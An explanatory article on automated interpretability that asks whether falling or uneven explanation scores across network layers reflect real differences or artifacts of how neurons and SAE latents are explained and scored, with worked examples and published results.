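# Whether layer-by-layer trends in neuron explanation scores come from the scoring method

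## How neurons are explained and scored automatically

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe what the parts of another neural network respond to. A describing model takes texts that activate some part of the network and writes a short description of them, such as "legal terms and court cases". A grading model then uses that description to predict where the same part will be active in other texts, and the description's score measures how good those predictions are. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, introduced the method, and other groups have since applied it to many networks.

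These networks process text in a sequence of layers, and the average explanation score differs from layer to layer. If the average falls towards the later layers, those layers may be harder to describe in words, or the fall may come from the choice of texts, the model that writes the explanations or the formula that scores them.

### Layers, neurons and SAE latents

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which updates them. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens in the passage, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to a running vector for the token, called the residual stream. After the last layer,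 the model predicts the next token, so early layers are closer to the input text and late layers are closer to the prediction.

A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers inside a feed-forward network. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, write the computation as

h = act(x W₁) W₂

where x is the vector that comes out of the attention step, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and act is a non-linear function. Neuron j is the j-th entry of act(x W₁). The value of that entry on a given token is the neuron's activation, and the neuron counts as active when the value is positive.

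Single neurons are awkward things to describe, because many of them are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get round this. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer, and it rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few reusable directions:

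x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction the SAE has learned, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly direction i is present. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) trains the SAE to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f‖₁. The first term is the error of the reconstruction x̂, and the second penalises the total strength of the fᵢ, with weight α, so that only a few of them are above zero on any one token. Each fᵢ is an SAE latent, and fᵢ(x) is its activation. An SAE usually has several times more latents than x has dimensions. Researchers commonly train a separate SAE for each layer they study, so latents from different layers come from different training runs.

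The word "unit" will cover both neurons and SAE latents, since the procedure for explaining them is the same.

### One unit, step by step

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that maintains an open-source version of the pipeline, gives the example of a unit that activates on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't".

Researchers first run the network over a large body of text and record the unit's activation on every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use 10 million tokens of web text, split into 256-token passages. Most units are inactive on nearly all tokens, so even a corpus of this size can contain few activations of a unit that rarely fires.

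The researchers pick passages from this record to show. According to *Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through the network and used the 20 with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues show 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each and compare several ways of choosing them, some using only the strongest activations and others the unit's whole range.

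The explainer is the language model that reads these passages and writes the explanation. Paulo and colleagues' prompt puts special marks around the activating tokens and lists their strengths after each excerpt. In one worked example, the marked tokens are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample explanation is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." For the "stop" unit, a good explainer would write something like "the word 'stop' after a negated verb such as 'don't' or 'won't'".

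Another language model, the scorer, then gets the explanation and a new set of passages, and predicts where the unit is active in them without seeing the activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, stress that these passages should not overlap with the ones the explainer saw, because otherwise an explanation can score well by describing the quirks of a few texts.

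Comparing the scorer's answers with a unit's recorded activations gives the unit a single score. Researchers then average the scores of all units in a layer, or more often a sample of them, to get the layer's score. If unit scores within a layer have a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, the mean of 100 sampled units has a standard error of 0.015, so a difference of about that size between layers could easily come from sampling.

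Oikarinen and colleagues put nearly all such procedures into one form. A score s(a, c) compares a vector a of the unit's activations over a dataset with a vector c that records how strongly the explained concept is present in each input. Studies can differ in the function s, who or what fills in c, whether the entries are tokens or whole passages, and the dataset. Any of these differences can change the score even when the network is the same.

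### The scores

The simulation score is the original one, and for this task the scorer goes by the name of simulator. The simulator predicts an activation for every token, on a scale from 0 to 10 in the version of Bills and colleagues. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations p and the real ones a over n tokens:

r = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / (σₐ σₚ)

where ā and p̄ are the means and σₐ and σₚ the standard deviations. A perfect match gives 1 and an unrelated prediction about 0. Suppose the passage is "please don't stop now", each word is one token, and the real activations are 0, 0, 8, 0. A prediction of 0, 0, 10, 0 scores 1, because correlation ignores scale. A prediction of 0, 10, 0, 0 has the activation one word too early and scores −0.33.

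Units are active so rarely that a random sample of text might contain no activations, which would leave the correlation undefined. The usual remedy is top-and-random sampling, which mixes the most strongly activating passages with randomly drawn ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, report that the original scores used five passages of each kind.

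Detection is a less demanding test, in which the scorer sees whole passages and predicts whether the unit is active anywhere in each one. Given "please don't stop now" and "the bus stop is closed", it should answer yes and no. It would still get full marks if it identified the wrong word as the active one in the first passage. EleutherAI builds the test from five activating passages from each tenth of the unit's activation distribution, weakest to strongest, plus twenty random passages that don't activate the unit.

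Fuzzing tests single tokens again but keeps the yes-or-no answer. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In "please don't stop now", the answer should be yes if "stop" is marked and no if "now" is marked. In EleutherAI's version, the wrongly marked passages also activate the neuron, but the marks are on randomly chosen tokens where the neuron is inactive.

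There are two common ways to turn yes-or-no answers into a score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on examples where the right answer is yes and the accuracy on examples where it is no, and guessing gives 0.5. The other is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which uses the scorer's confidence as well as its yes-or-no answers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies AUROC to fuzzing and detection. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. If two activating passages get confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two silent ones get 0.7 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. "No information"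 corresponds to 0 for a simulation score and 0.5 for an AUROC, so the two should not be plotted on the same axis.

Precision and recall measure different kinds of error in an explanation. Precision is the share of inputs matching the explanation that activate the unit. Recall is the share of inputs activating the unit that match the explanation. Suppose the example unit is active on ten of 1,000 passages, six containing "don't stop" and four containing "won't stop", and another 40 passages contain "stop" in other settings. The explanation "the word 'stop'" matches 50 passages, ten of them correctly, so its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 1. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" matches six passages, all correctly, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6. Researchers often combine the two measures in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.33 for the broad explanation and 0.75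 for the narrow one.

Both measures need a rule for what counts as active. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, whereas the recall formula used by Oikarinen and colleagues counts only the highest activations. An explanation that fits a unit's strongest activations but misses its weak ones will have lower recall when every activation above zero counts.

### When a trend can mislead

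A depth trend is a systematic change in the average explanation score from early to late layers. Part of the trend is an artifact if that part would disappear or change under another sound method of explaining or scoring the same units.

All the scores have biases, but a bias alone does not produce a trend. Write S(ℓ) for the average score at layer ℓ, T(ℓ) for the average that a faultless method would give, and B(ℓ) for the bias, so that S(ℓ) = T(ℓ) + B(ℓ). The difference between a late and an early layer is then

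S(late) − S(early) = [T(late) − T(early)] + [B(late) − B(early)]

If the bias is the same at every layer, the second bracket is zero, however large the bias. For example, a scorer that rates every explanation 0.2 too low shifts the scores down equally at every layer, so the trend doesn't change. A scorer that shrinks all scores by the same factor flattens a trend but cannot create or reverse one. A bias can do that only if it depends on something that varies with depth.

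Scoring bias can vary with depth indirectly, through the mix of units in each layer. A unit is token-local if its activation depends only on the current token or its close neighbours, and context-dependent if it depends on meaning or structure spread over a longer passage. A scorer might score token-local units correctly but context-dependent ones 0.2 too low in every layer. If 10 percent of the units in an early layer are context-dependent and 60 percent in a late one, the average bias is −0.02 in the early layer and −0.12 in the late one. The average score then falls by 0.10 between them even if the explanations are equally good. The same effect can hide a real trend, so similar average scores across layers don't prove that the layers are alike.

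A trend can mislead when the scores don't reflect how accurate the explanations are. The scorer may be unable to apply an accurate explanation, or the test passages may be too easy to expose a wrong one. Huang and colleagues argue that simulation scores have the second problem because, when half the test passages are random text, they seldom include text that fits an overly broad explanation but doesn't activate the neuron. For the explanation "the word 'stop'", those would be passages about bus stops. Changing the scoring while keeping the explanations fixed is the way to look for this error.

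A unit can also get a fair but low score because the explainer missed a good explanation for it. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to miss units that are active over long stretches, since the explainer sees only 32 tokens at a time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that units in late layers may be more complex because they build on earlier ones, and that their effect on the output may often explain them better than the text that activates them. A better explainer, or one given different evidence, should raise the scores of such units.

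Both kinds of failure differ from the case in which no short explanation exists. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the method that a neuron may be highly polysemantic, or may represent something people have no word for. A low score is then correct, and if such neurons are more common in late layers, the trend is real. For SAE latents, Cunningham and colleagues also mention that the SAE itself may work less well at some depths. The latents there would then really be harder to explain, but because of the SAE rather than the layer it was trained on.

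Scores can also mislead when neither the explainer nor the scorer makes a mistake, because they may reflect the input text rather than what the network learned. Heap and colleagues argue that high scores can arise from simple statistical properties of the text, or from the architecture of the network before any training. A network with random weights still gives the token "stop" the same starting vector each time it occurs, so some unit may be active on "stop" and little else. "The word 'stop'" is a correct explanation of that unit and deserves its high score, though the network has learned nothing about stopping. If the share of the score that doesn't depend on training changes from layer to layer, it will produce a trend unrelated to learning, and changing the explainer or the scorer will not remove that trend. Comparing the network layer by layer with an untrained copy put through the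 same pipeline would help show whether this is happening.

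## Layer-by-layer scores in published studies

Average explanation scores fall with depth in some published studies but not others. Scores fall towards the later layers of GPT-2 XL, the language model Bills and colleagues studied. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, also found a fall in BERT, an older Google language model. In Gemma 2 9B, a more recent Google model, Paulo and colleagues found the lowest scores in the first few layers and roughly level scores after that. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the method to an image-processing network, where scores go up and down across the layers.

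| Study | Network | Unit | Score | Test material | Shape of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | neurons | simulation | random passages; top-and-random reported separately | falls |
| Singh and colleagues | BERT | dictionary factors, similar to SAE latents | extra activation on text written to fit the explanation | generated sentences | falls |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | SAE latents | fuzzing and detection | passages from the whole activation range, plus inactive ones | low in the first layers, then level |
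| Chiaburu and colleagues | DINOv2 (images) | SAE latents | simulation | top-and-random images | uneven, highest at layer 5 |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | DINOv2 (images) | raw coordinates of the activation vector | simulation | top-and-random images | uneven, highest at layer 2, with most units missing there |

The trend across layers varies between these studies, so they don't support a general rule that later layers are harder to describe. They also don't show that the trends are artifacts. Any two of the studies differ in the network and the test material, and most pairs also differ in the unit and the score. The disagreement could come from a real difference between GPT-2 XL and Gemma or from a flaw in one of the methods.

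### Falling scores in GPT-2 XL and BERT

OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. Over 1,000 of the explanations, or roughly one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 for layer 10 and describe the scores as low in general and even lower in deeper layers.

OpenAI reports that its method worked worse on larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". Larger models usually have more layers, so a drop in scores with depth would lower their averages. But size could also matter by itself, and separating the two would require comparing layers at the same depth in small and large models. Even if depth is the cause, the remark doesn't establish whether neurons in later layers are inherently harder to describe or the pipeline handles them badly.

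The fall in scores may also depend on the test passages. Atkinson and Feucht call the top-and-random scores "more encouraging" than the falling ones, but don't describe how the top-and-random scores change with depth.

Another experiment in layer 10 suggests that scores depend heavily on the choice of unit. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in the layer's activations and explained each one in the usual way. They then adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulator's predictions, and repeated both steps. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Much of that gain comes from optimising the score itself. Still, layer 10 evidently contains directions that short explanations fit well, even though its neurons score low on average. The fall in scores across GPT-2 XL's layers could partly reflect how each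 layer spreads its content over neurons.

The fall in BERT comes from a quite different test, which Singh and colleagues call SASC (Summarize and Score). Their units are 1,500 "transformer factors", directions that earlier researchers had proposed as a readable way to break up BERT's activations. SASC runs three-word phrases from a body of text through the network and finds the 50 that activate a factor most. GPT-3 reads a random 30 of these and writes five candidate explanations. For each candidate it then writes 20 sentences, half of them related to the explanation and half not. The score is

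score = (mean activation on related sentences − mean activation on unrelated sentences) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the factor's activation over the original text. Suppose a factor with the explanation "food preparation" averages 0.9 on sentences about cooking and 0.3 on the others, and σ is 0.3. The score is then 2. SASC keeps whichever candidate scores highest.

BERT's mean score over all layers is 1.77, and scores tend to decrease in later layers. Singh and colleagues also ran SASC on 1,500 models of small brain regions, which predict brain scans of people listening to stories. These averaged 1.27. BERT's early layers generally score higher than the brain models, and its final layers score about the same.

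This supports the GPT-2 XL result because SASC doesn't use a language model to predict activations. GPT-3 writes the test sentences and BERT's response to them determines the score, so a weakness specific to simulation can't explain both falls. The factors also come from one dictionary shared by all 13 layers, so differences in quality between separately trained SAEs can't explain the fall in BERT. However, a shared dictionary may fit some layers better than others.

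Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC misses patterns that need long context, because it gives GPT-3 only three words at a time. For example, SASC explained one factor as "versions or translations", while humans had labeled it "repetitive structure detector". Three words are hardly enough to show that a structure repeats. If BERT's later layers contain more context-dependent units, SASC would score those layers lower even where good short explanations of the units exist.

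Singh and colleagues tried other phrase lengths. SASC recovered the right explanation for 88 percent of 54 artificial units with three-word phrases and 82 percent with two-word phrases, and four-word phrases gave similar results. But each of these units responds to a known property of the text, such as being about maths, and three words are often enough to recognise a topic. The test doesn't show how well SASC explains units that depend on a whole passage. Singh and colleagues say only that the deeper BERT factors are harder to explain *with SASC*.

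### Low scores in the first layers of Gemma

Paulo and colleagues plot median fuzzing and detection accuracy for SAEs with 131,000 latents each, using about 300 explanations per point. They used Llama 3.1 70B both to write and to score the explanations. On a test set of over 500 latents from this family of SAEs, the median fuzzing accuracy was 0.76, and the middle half scored between 0.67 and 0.86. By a rough calculation, that spread makes the median of 300 latents uncertain by about 0.01. A drop of several hundredths over the later layers would therefore have been visible, but Paulo and colleagues describe the scores there as constant.

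The low scores in the first layers are more surprising, because these layers have had little chance to combine information from different tokens. Most of their units should therefore respond to individual tokens and be easy to explain. Paulo and colleagues don't say why the scores are low, but they print some randomly chosen examples. One latent in layer 0 has the explanation "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects" and scores 0.70 and 0.57 on the two tests. A latent in layer 5 that responds to feminine pronouns and nouns scores 0.95 and 0.88. The layer 0 latent may really respond to a mix of unrelated nouns, or the explainer may have missed a narrower pattern and given an overly broad description. Another layer 0 latent, which responds to adjectives such as "experienced" and "skilled", scores 0.88 and 0.83, so not every latent in that layer is hard to explain.

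The SAEs' sparsity, the average number of latents active on a token, varies from layer to layer, but this doesn't seem to explain the trend in scores. The average is 30 to 36 in layers 0 to 2 and 32 to 35 in layers 16 to 23, although the scores level off well before layer 16.

Latents that rarely activate also complicate comparisons between layers, because explaining a latent requires examples of it activating. In the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, an average of 15 percent of each layer's latents never activated, and 30 percent activated no more than 200 times. The published medians therefore describe the more active part of each dictionary. With text closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1 percent of latents never activated. If this share differs between layers, the choice of text changes which latents are compared at each layer.

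Other tests of Gemma models can give a different profile. *CE-Bench* (2025), for example, found its highest scores in the middle layers of the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

### Uneven and missing scores in a vision network

Images have no tokens to show an explainer, so Chiaburu and colleagues divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every square. A language model reads the captions and a unit's activations and writes an explanation. It then predicts the activations for the squares of ten more images, five strongly activating and five random, which gives a simulation score.

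Chiaburu and colleagues compared four layers of DINOv2, an image network from Meta, on photographs of birds. The average scores for SAE latents were 0.30 at layer 2, 0.40 at layer 5, 0.30 at layer 8 and 0.35 at the final layer. They conclude that earlier layers are more interpretable. The scores only partly support this, because layer 2 scored below the final layer. But the final layer did not score highest, at least for these SAEs and photographs.

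The average score varied more across image sets, with a range of 0.14, than across the four layers, with a range of 0.10. With the same type of SAE at the final layer, the average was 0.35 for the birds, 0.28 for a selection from ImageNet (a large collection of everyday images) and 0.20 for Caltech 101, another collection of objects. Chiaburu and colleagues compared layers only on the birds, so layer 5 might not score highest on other images.

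The captions could introduce a bias that varies with depth. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that captioning loses visual information, so a low score can't be attributed entirely to the latents. If layer 2 responds mostly to fine textures and edges that the captions leave out, this loss would lower its scores more than those of a layer that responds to branches or water.

They also scored the raw coordinates of DINOv2's activation vectors, without an SAE. The average score was again highest at an early layer: 0.30 at layer 2, 0.28 at layer 5, 0.24 at layer 8 and 0.28 at the final layer. But many of these units have no score, because the correlation is undefined when a unit is inactive on every test square and the language model correctly predicts all zeros. This happened for 181 units at layer 2, 167 at layer 5, 127 at layer 8 and only 2 at the final layer. Since the selection procedure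 keeps the 200 most active units, the layer 2 average seems to cover only 19.

Chiaburu and colleagues reasonably leave out the undefined cases, but the result depends heavily on that decision. Assuming 200 units per layer, the layer 2 average would drop to 0.03 if each undefined case counted as 0, and rise to 0.93 if each counted as 1 because the prediction was right. The final layer's average would stay between 0.27 and 0.28 under either rule. The early advantage of the raw coordinates is therefore weak evidence. The SAE averages at the four layers are better evidence because they come with no such warning.

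### Comparisons within one network

Because the studies differ in many ways, comparisons within a single network are more informative. Paulo and colleagues tested several kinds of unit in Gemma 2 9B. Median fuzzing accuracy was 0.76 for SAEs with 131,000 latents, 0.73 for SAEs with 16,000 and 0.62 for neurons, even though they counted a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 strongest on a token. Such a gap between neurons and latents changes a trend across layers only if its size varies by layer.

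Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) give evidence in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that such gaps can depend on the layer. They trained three types of SAE on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, and mainly compared the explanation scores of two. The ordinary type reproduces its own layer's activations, while the other learns to preserve the network's output and the activations of later layers. They computed simulation scores for about 200 latents from each SAE, using strongly activating passages.

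The outcome depended on how they paired the SAEs. When both types had a similar number of active latents per token, their average scores didn't differ. When both degraded the network's predictions by a similar amount, the output-preserving type scored higher at layers 2 and 6, but not significantly higher at layer 10. The slope of scores by depth could therefore differ between the two types of SAE, even in the same network and with the same scoring method. This evidence covers only three layers, and the non-significant difference at layer 10 doesn't prove that the gap there is zero.

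Braun and colleagues' layers are also hard to compare on equal terms, because they paired SAEs only within each layer. Among the ordinary SAEs that they paired by damage to predictions, the layer 2 SAE has 74 active latents per token and the layer 10 SAE has 163. Among those that they paired by sparsity, the figures are 18 and 75. In both sets, comparing layer 2 with layer 10 also means comparing a sparser dictionary with a denser one.

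Some indirect evidence suggests that context-dependent latents get lower scores. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, recorded which latents were active on a noun such as "shovel" in a short sentence, then put one to five adjectives, such as "yellow", in front of it. Typically, between 20 and 60 percent of the latents switched off, and the losses were often larger in deeper layers. The latents that switched off had slightly lower explanation scores than those that stayed on, which Bolik and colleagues treat as weak evidence that current methods explain such latents less well.

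This could make the average score fall across layers as the mix of units changes, but probably only slightly. If the sensitive latents score 0.05 lower and their share grows by 40 percentage points, the average falls by only 0.02. Gemma 2 9B could have an effect of that size and still show the flat profile that Paulo and colleagues found.

*From Input to Output* (2026) gives the clearest sign that explanations themselves can create a depth trend. It uses an AI agent to revise explanations of SAE latents over several rounds. One of its scores measures how well an explanation captures a latent's effect on the network's output. Before revision, this score averaged 0.468 in layer 24 and 0.230 in layer 0. After revision, the averages were 0.697 and 0.682, so the gap fell from 0.238 to 0.015. If the agent improved the explanations and didn't merely fit them to the scoring test, nearly all of the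 original gap was an artifact in the sense used here.

Revision did not remove every difference between layers. On a separate "Functional" score, layer 18 improved from 2.62 to 3.94, matching layer 0's final score, while layer 24 finished higher at 4.28. *From Input to Output* also describes what the latents in each layer respond to. Those in layer 0 often respond to parts of words, capital letters and punctuation, while many in layer 18 respond to meaning. The explanations for these layer 18 latents often needed several rounds of revision, so a pipeline that stops after the first attempt may underrate the latents.

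## What the scoring formulas reward

Better explanations can close much of the gap in scores between layers, as they did in *From Input to Output*, but the gap also depends on how the score is calculated. Simulation, fuzzing and detection can give very different scores to the same explanation, and how much they differ depends on the kind of unit. If early and late layers contain different kinds of unit, switching scoring methods can change the slope of the trend across layers even when the explanations stay the same.

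### What a correlation measures

The simulation score is easiest to analyse when a unit is either on or off and the scorer answers yes or no for every token. Real activations vary in strength, but Paulo and colleagues argue that this simplification loses little for SAE latents. Because a latent is inactive on almost all tokens, they expect an on-or-off prediction to capture most of its variance.

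Every token then falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) matches the explanation and activates the unit. A false positive (FP) matches the explanation but doesn't activate the unit. A false negative (FN) activates the unit without matching the explanation, and a true negative (TN) does neither. With these counts, the Pearson correlation becomes

r = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

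Statisticians call this the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. For a unit that is rarely active, nearly every token is a true negative. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, works out what happens as TN grows and the other three counts stay fixed. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by TN turns the numerator into TP − FP·FN/TN, which approaches TP. In the denominator, (TN + FP)/TN and (TN + FN)/TN both approach 1. This leaves

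r ≈ TP / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)) = √(precision × recall)

because precision is TP/(TP + FP) and recall is TP/(TP + FN).

The approximation is close for rare units. If the unit is active on a share q of tokens and the explanation matches a share m, the exact value is

r = (√(precision × recall) − √(qm)) / √((1 − q)(1 − m))

When q and m are both 0.001, the exact value differs from the approximation by about 0.001 at most.

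Precision and recall have equal weight in this formula, so halving either one multiplies the correlation by about 0.71. Yet Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) write in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the score of Bills and colleagues "disproportionately depends on recall", and EleutherAI also calls simulation biased toward recall. That bias can't come from the formula, so it must come from the text on which researchers compute the score.

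### The "stop" neuron

EleutherAI's "stop" example comes from a "don't stop" neuron that Leo Gao found while working on the paper by Bills and colleagues. Gao noticed that the explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues describe the neuron as active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and report that an explanation covering every "stop" still scores high.

Suppose the test text consists of five strongly activating passages and five random ones. Three of the activating passages contain "don't stop" and two contain "can't stop". If "stop" makes up one in 10,000 tokens and each passage has 32 tokens, the chance that any of the five random passages contains the word is less than 2 percent. The explanation "the word 'stop'" will therefore almost always match the five active tokens and nothing else. When it does, its precision, recall and correlation are all 1.

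If 15 passages that use "stop" in other ways, such as "the bus stop is closed", replace the random passages, the same explanation has five true positives, 15 false positives and no false negatives. Precision drops to 0.25 and recall stays at 1, so the correlation is about √0.25 = 0.5. The exact formula gives 0.49 for 20 passages of 32 tokens.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision, top-and-random | Correlation, top-and-random | Precision, with other uses of "stop" | Correlation, with other uses of "stop" |
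|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.6 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.77 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the top-and-random passages, the broad explanation scores as well as the exact one and better than the narrow one, even though every match of the narrow one is correct. On the passages with other uses of "stop", the narrow explanation scores higher than the broad one. Huang and colleagues criticise scoring on random text because precision hardly ever drops there, which leaves recall to decide the score. They found a precision of only 0.64 even among the best-scored neurons. Human evaluations can have a similar problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues write in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations typically cover only the inputs with the highest activations, which makes their results unreliable.

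This bias inflates some units' scores more than others. If a neuron is active on every "stop", the broad explanation is correct and should score 1. A neuron that fires on "stop" only with "don't" or "can't" gets the same score, though the explanation would score 0.5 on the harder passages. Gao and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become sparser and more specific. If late layers contain more units with such conditions, top-and-random sampling would inflate late scores most, which could hide a real fall across layers but couldn't produce a false one.

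### Strengths and frequent activations

Real activations do have strengths, and these can change which explanation scores best. Suppose a unit is active on ten tokens, five with strength 8 and five with strength 2, and the scorer still answers only yes or no. For a rare unit, the means in the correlation formula are close to zero, which leaves

r ≈ Σ aᵢpᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ pᵢ²)

An explanation that covers all ten tokens scores 50/√(340 × 10) = 0.86. One that covers only the five strong tokens scores 40/√(340 × 5) = 0.97. The incomplete explanation scores higher even though its recall is 0.5. A simulator can avoid this by predicting lower values for the weak tokens, but only if the explanation lets it recognise them. This effect could alter a trend across layers only if the spread of strengths changed from layer to layer.

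The approximation √(precision × recall) also fails for units that are active on a large share of tokens. If a unit is active on half of all tokens and a random half of all tokens is marked, precision and recall are both about 0.5, so the approximation gives 0.5, but the true correlation is zero. Scores that ignore true negatives can be too high for such units. For that unit, the explanation "any text" gets an F1 of 0.67, even though it carries no information. Gao and colleagues mention a related problem in their own precision and recall tests, where dense token patterns are trivial to explain.

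These frequently active units can differ by depth. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts the frequently active latents in every layer of a network into types. One type appears early in the network and responds to a token's position relative to the start of a sentence, paragraph or context. A scorer that sees only a short excerpt can't tell how far the excerpt is from the start of the full context, so it would probably score some of these latents too low. This should barely change a layer's average, at least in GPT-2. EleutherAI found that latents tracking absolute position were more common in that model's earlier layers, but they made up less than 0.1 percent of every layer. Even if each lost a full point, the average would fall by less than 0.001.

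### Finding the token or recognising the passage

Paulo and colleagues call detection more "forgiving" than simulation because the scorer doesn't have to find the active token. They say fuzzing is the score most similar to simulation.

*Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* (2024) describes a neuron that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Someone who knows this can predict almost perfectly which tokens activate the neuron, and can also tell which passages do. The paper describes another neuron that is active only in medical text, such as abstracts of medical papers.

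Suppose the medical neuron is active on a third of the tokens in medical passages, and the explanation is "medical text". On five medical passages and five others, a scorer that marks every token in the medical passages as active has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.33, and the exact formula gives a correlation of 0.45. The same explanation gets a perfect score on detection, because it separates the medical passages from the others.

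Even a latent that follows a topic closely may be inactive on occasional tokens. Some SAEs keep only the strongest latents on each token, so a weakly active latent can drop out and return one token later. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measured these gaps in the 1,000 most frequently active latents at each layer. For a typical latent, 5 to 11 percent of active stretches stopped for exactly one token and then resumed. A simulator that marks the whole stretch as active will get those tokens wrong, but the gaps don't affect detection scores.

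Detection has a different weakness with common tokens. Paulo and colleagues observe that an explanation that names the right tokens but leaves out the context can still score high on fuzzing, but will score lower on detection, especially if the tokens are common. For example, a unit might be active on "the" in legal documents and have the explanation "the word 'the'". In fuzzing, the scorer accepts marks on "the" and rejects marks on other words. These answers are all correct because every "the" in a legal passage activates the unit.

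In detection, the same scorer says yes to any passage containing "the". If a token makes up a share f of all text and the passages have n tokens, the chance that a random passage doesn't contain it is about (1 − f)ⁿ. The scorer says no only to those passages, and it correctly says yes to every activating one, so

balanced accuracy ≈ (1 + (1 − f)ⁿ) / 2

| Share of tokens | Balanced accuracy, 32-token passages | Balanced accuracy, 128-token passages |
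|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (roughly as common as "the") | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The figures are rough because words cluster in real text, but in passages of 32 tokens, leaving out the context lowers the score by 0.40 for the most common token and only 0.02 for the rarest. The loss comes from the missing condition, so a unit that is active on every "the" doesn't have this problem, because the passages that don't activate it contain no "the".

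The loss also depends on how researchers combine the scorer's answers. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use 128-token passages and take the harmonic mean of the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages that it rejects. If those shares are 1 and 0.2, close to the values for "the" in the 32-token case, balanced accuracy is 0.60 but the harmonic mean is 0.33.

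For rare tokens, detection has the opposite problem, because balanced accuracy can't detect poor precision when the classes are very unequal in size (*The MCC-F1 curve*, 2020). Oikarinen and colleagues test scoring formulas by adding extra labels to a concept, and a similar check can be done with hypothetical numbers. Suppose a unit is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and an explanation matches exactly those. If the explanation also matched 100 inactive passages, its precision would drop to 0.5 and its correlation to 0.71, but its balanced accuracy would still be 0.9995. A detection test with 20 random inactive passages would have only about a 2 percent chance of including any of the 100 wrongly matched ones.

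### How the choice of score could tilt a trend

If early layers contain more units that respond to specific tokens, simulation scoring should raise their scores relative to late layers, where more units may respond to a topic without a fixed token. Detection scoring could lower early-layer scores if many early units are active on common tokens under conditions their explanations omit. Both effects are inferred from how the tests work, and none of the layer profiles establishes them.

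The Gemma profile only partly supports the inference. Detection scores are low in the first layers, as expected, but fuzzing scores are low there too, even though fuzzing should favour token-local units. Something other than the common-token problem must be lowering fuzzing scores in those layers.

There is better evidence that the scores can disagree about individual units. EleutherAI averaged the detection and fuzzing scores for each explanation, and the average had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. Squaring this gives 0.37, so more than 60 percent of the variation in one measure has no linear relation to the other. When EleutherAI gave the explainer randomly sampled activating passages, detection and fuzzing scores had no correlation with each other.

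Some of that disagreement may come from the scorer. EleutherAI reports that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples", possibly because the task is too hard. Its fuzzing test has 50 correctly marked passages and 20 wrongly marked ones, so a scorer that accepted every mark would get a plain accuracy of 0.71 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The more often the scorer accepts every mark, the less the fuzzing score depends on the explanation, and the less any real difference between layers shows up in the scores.

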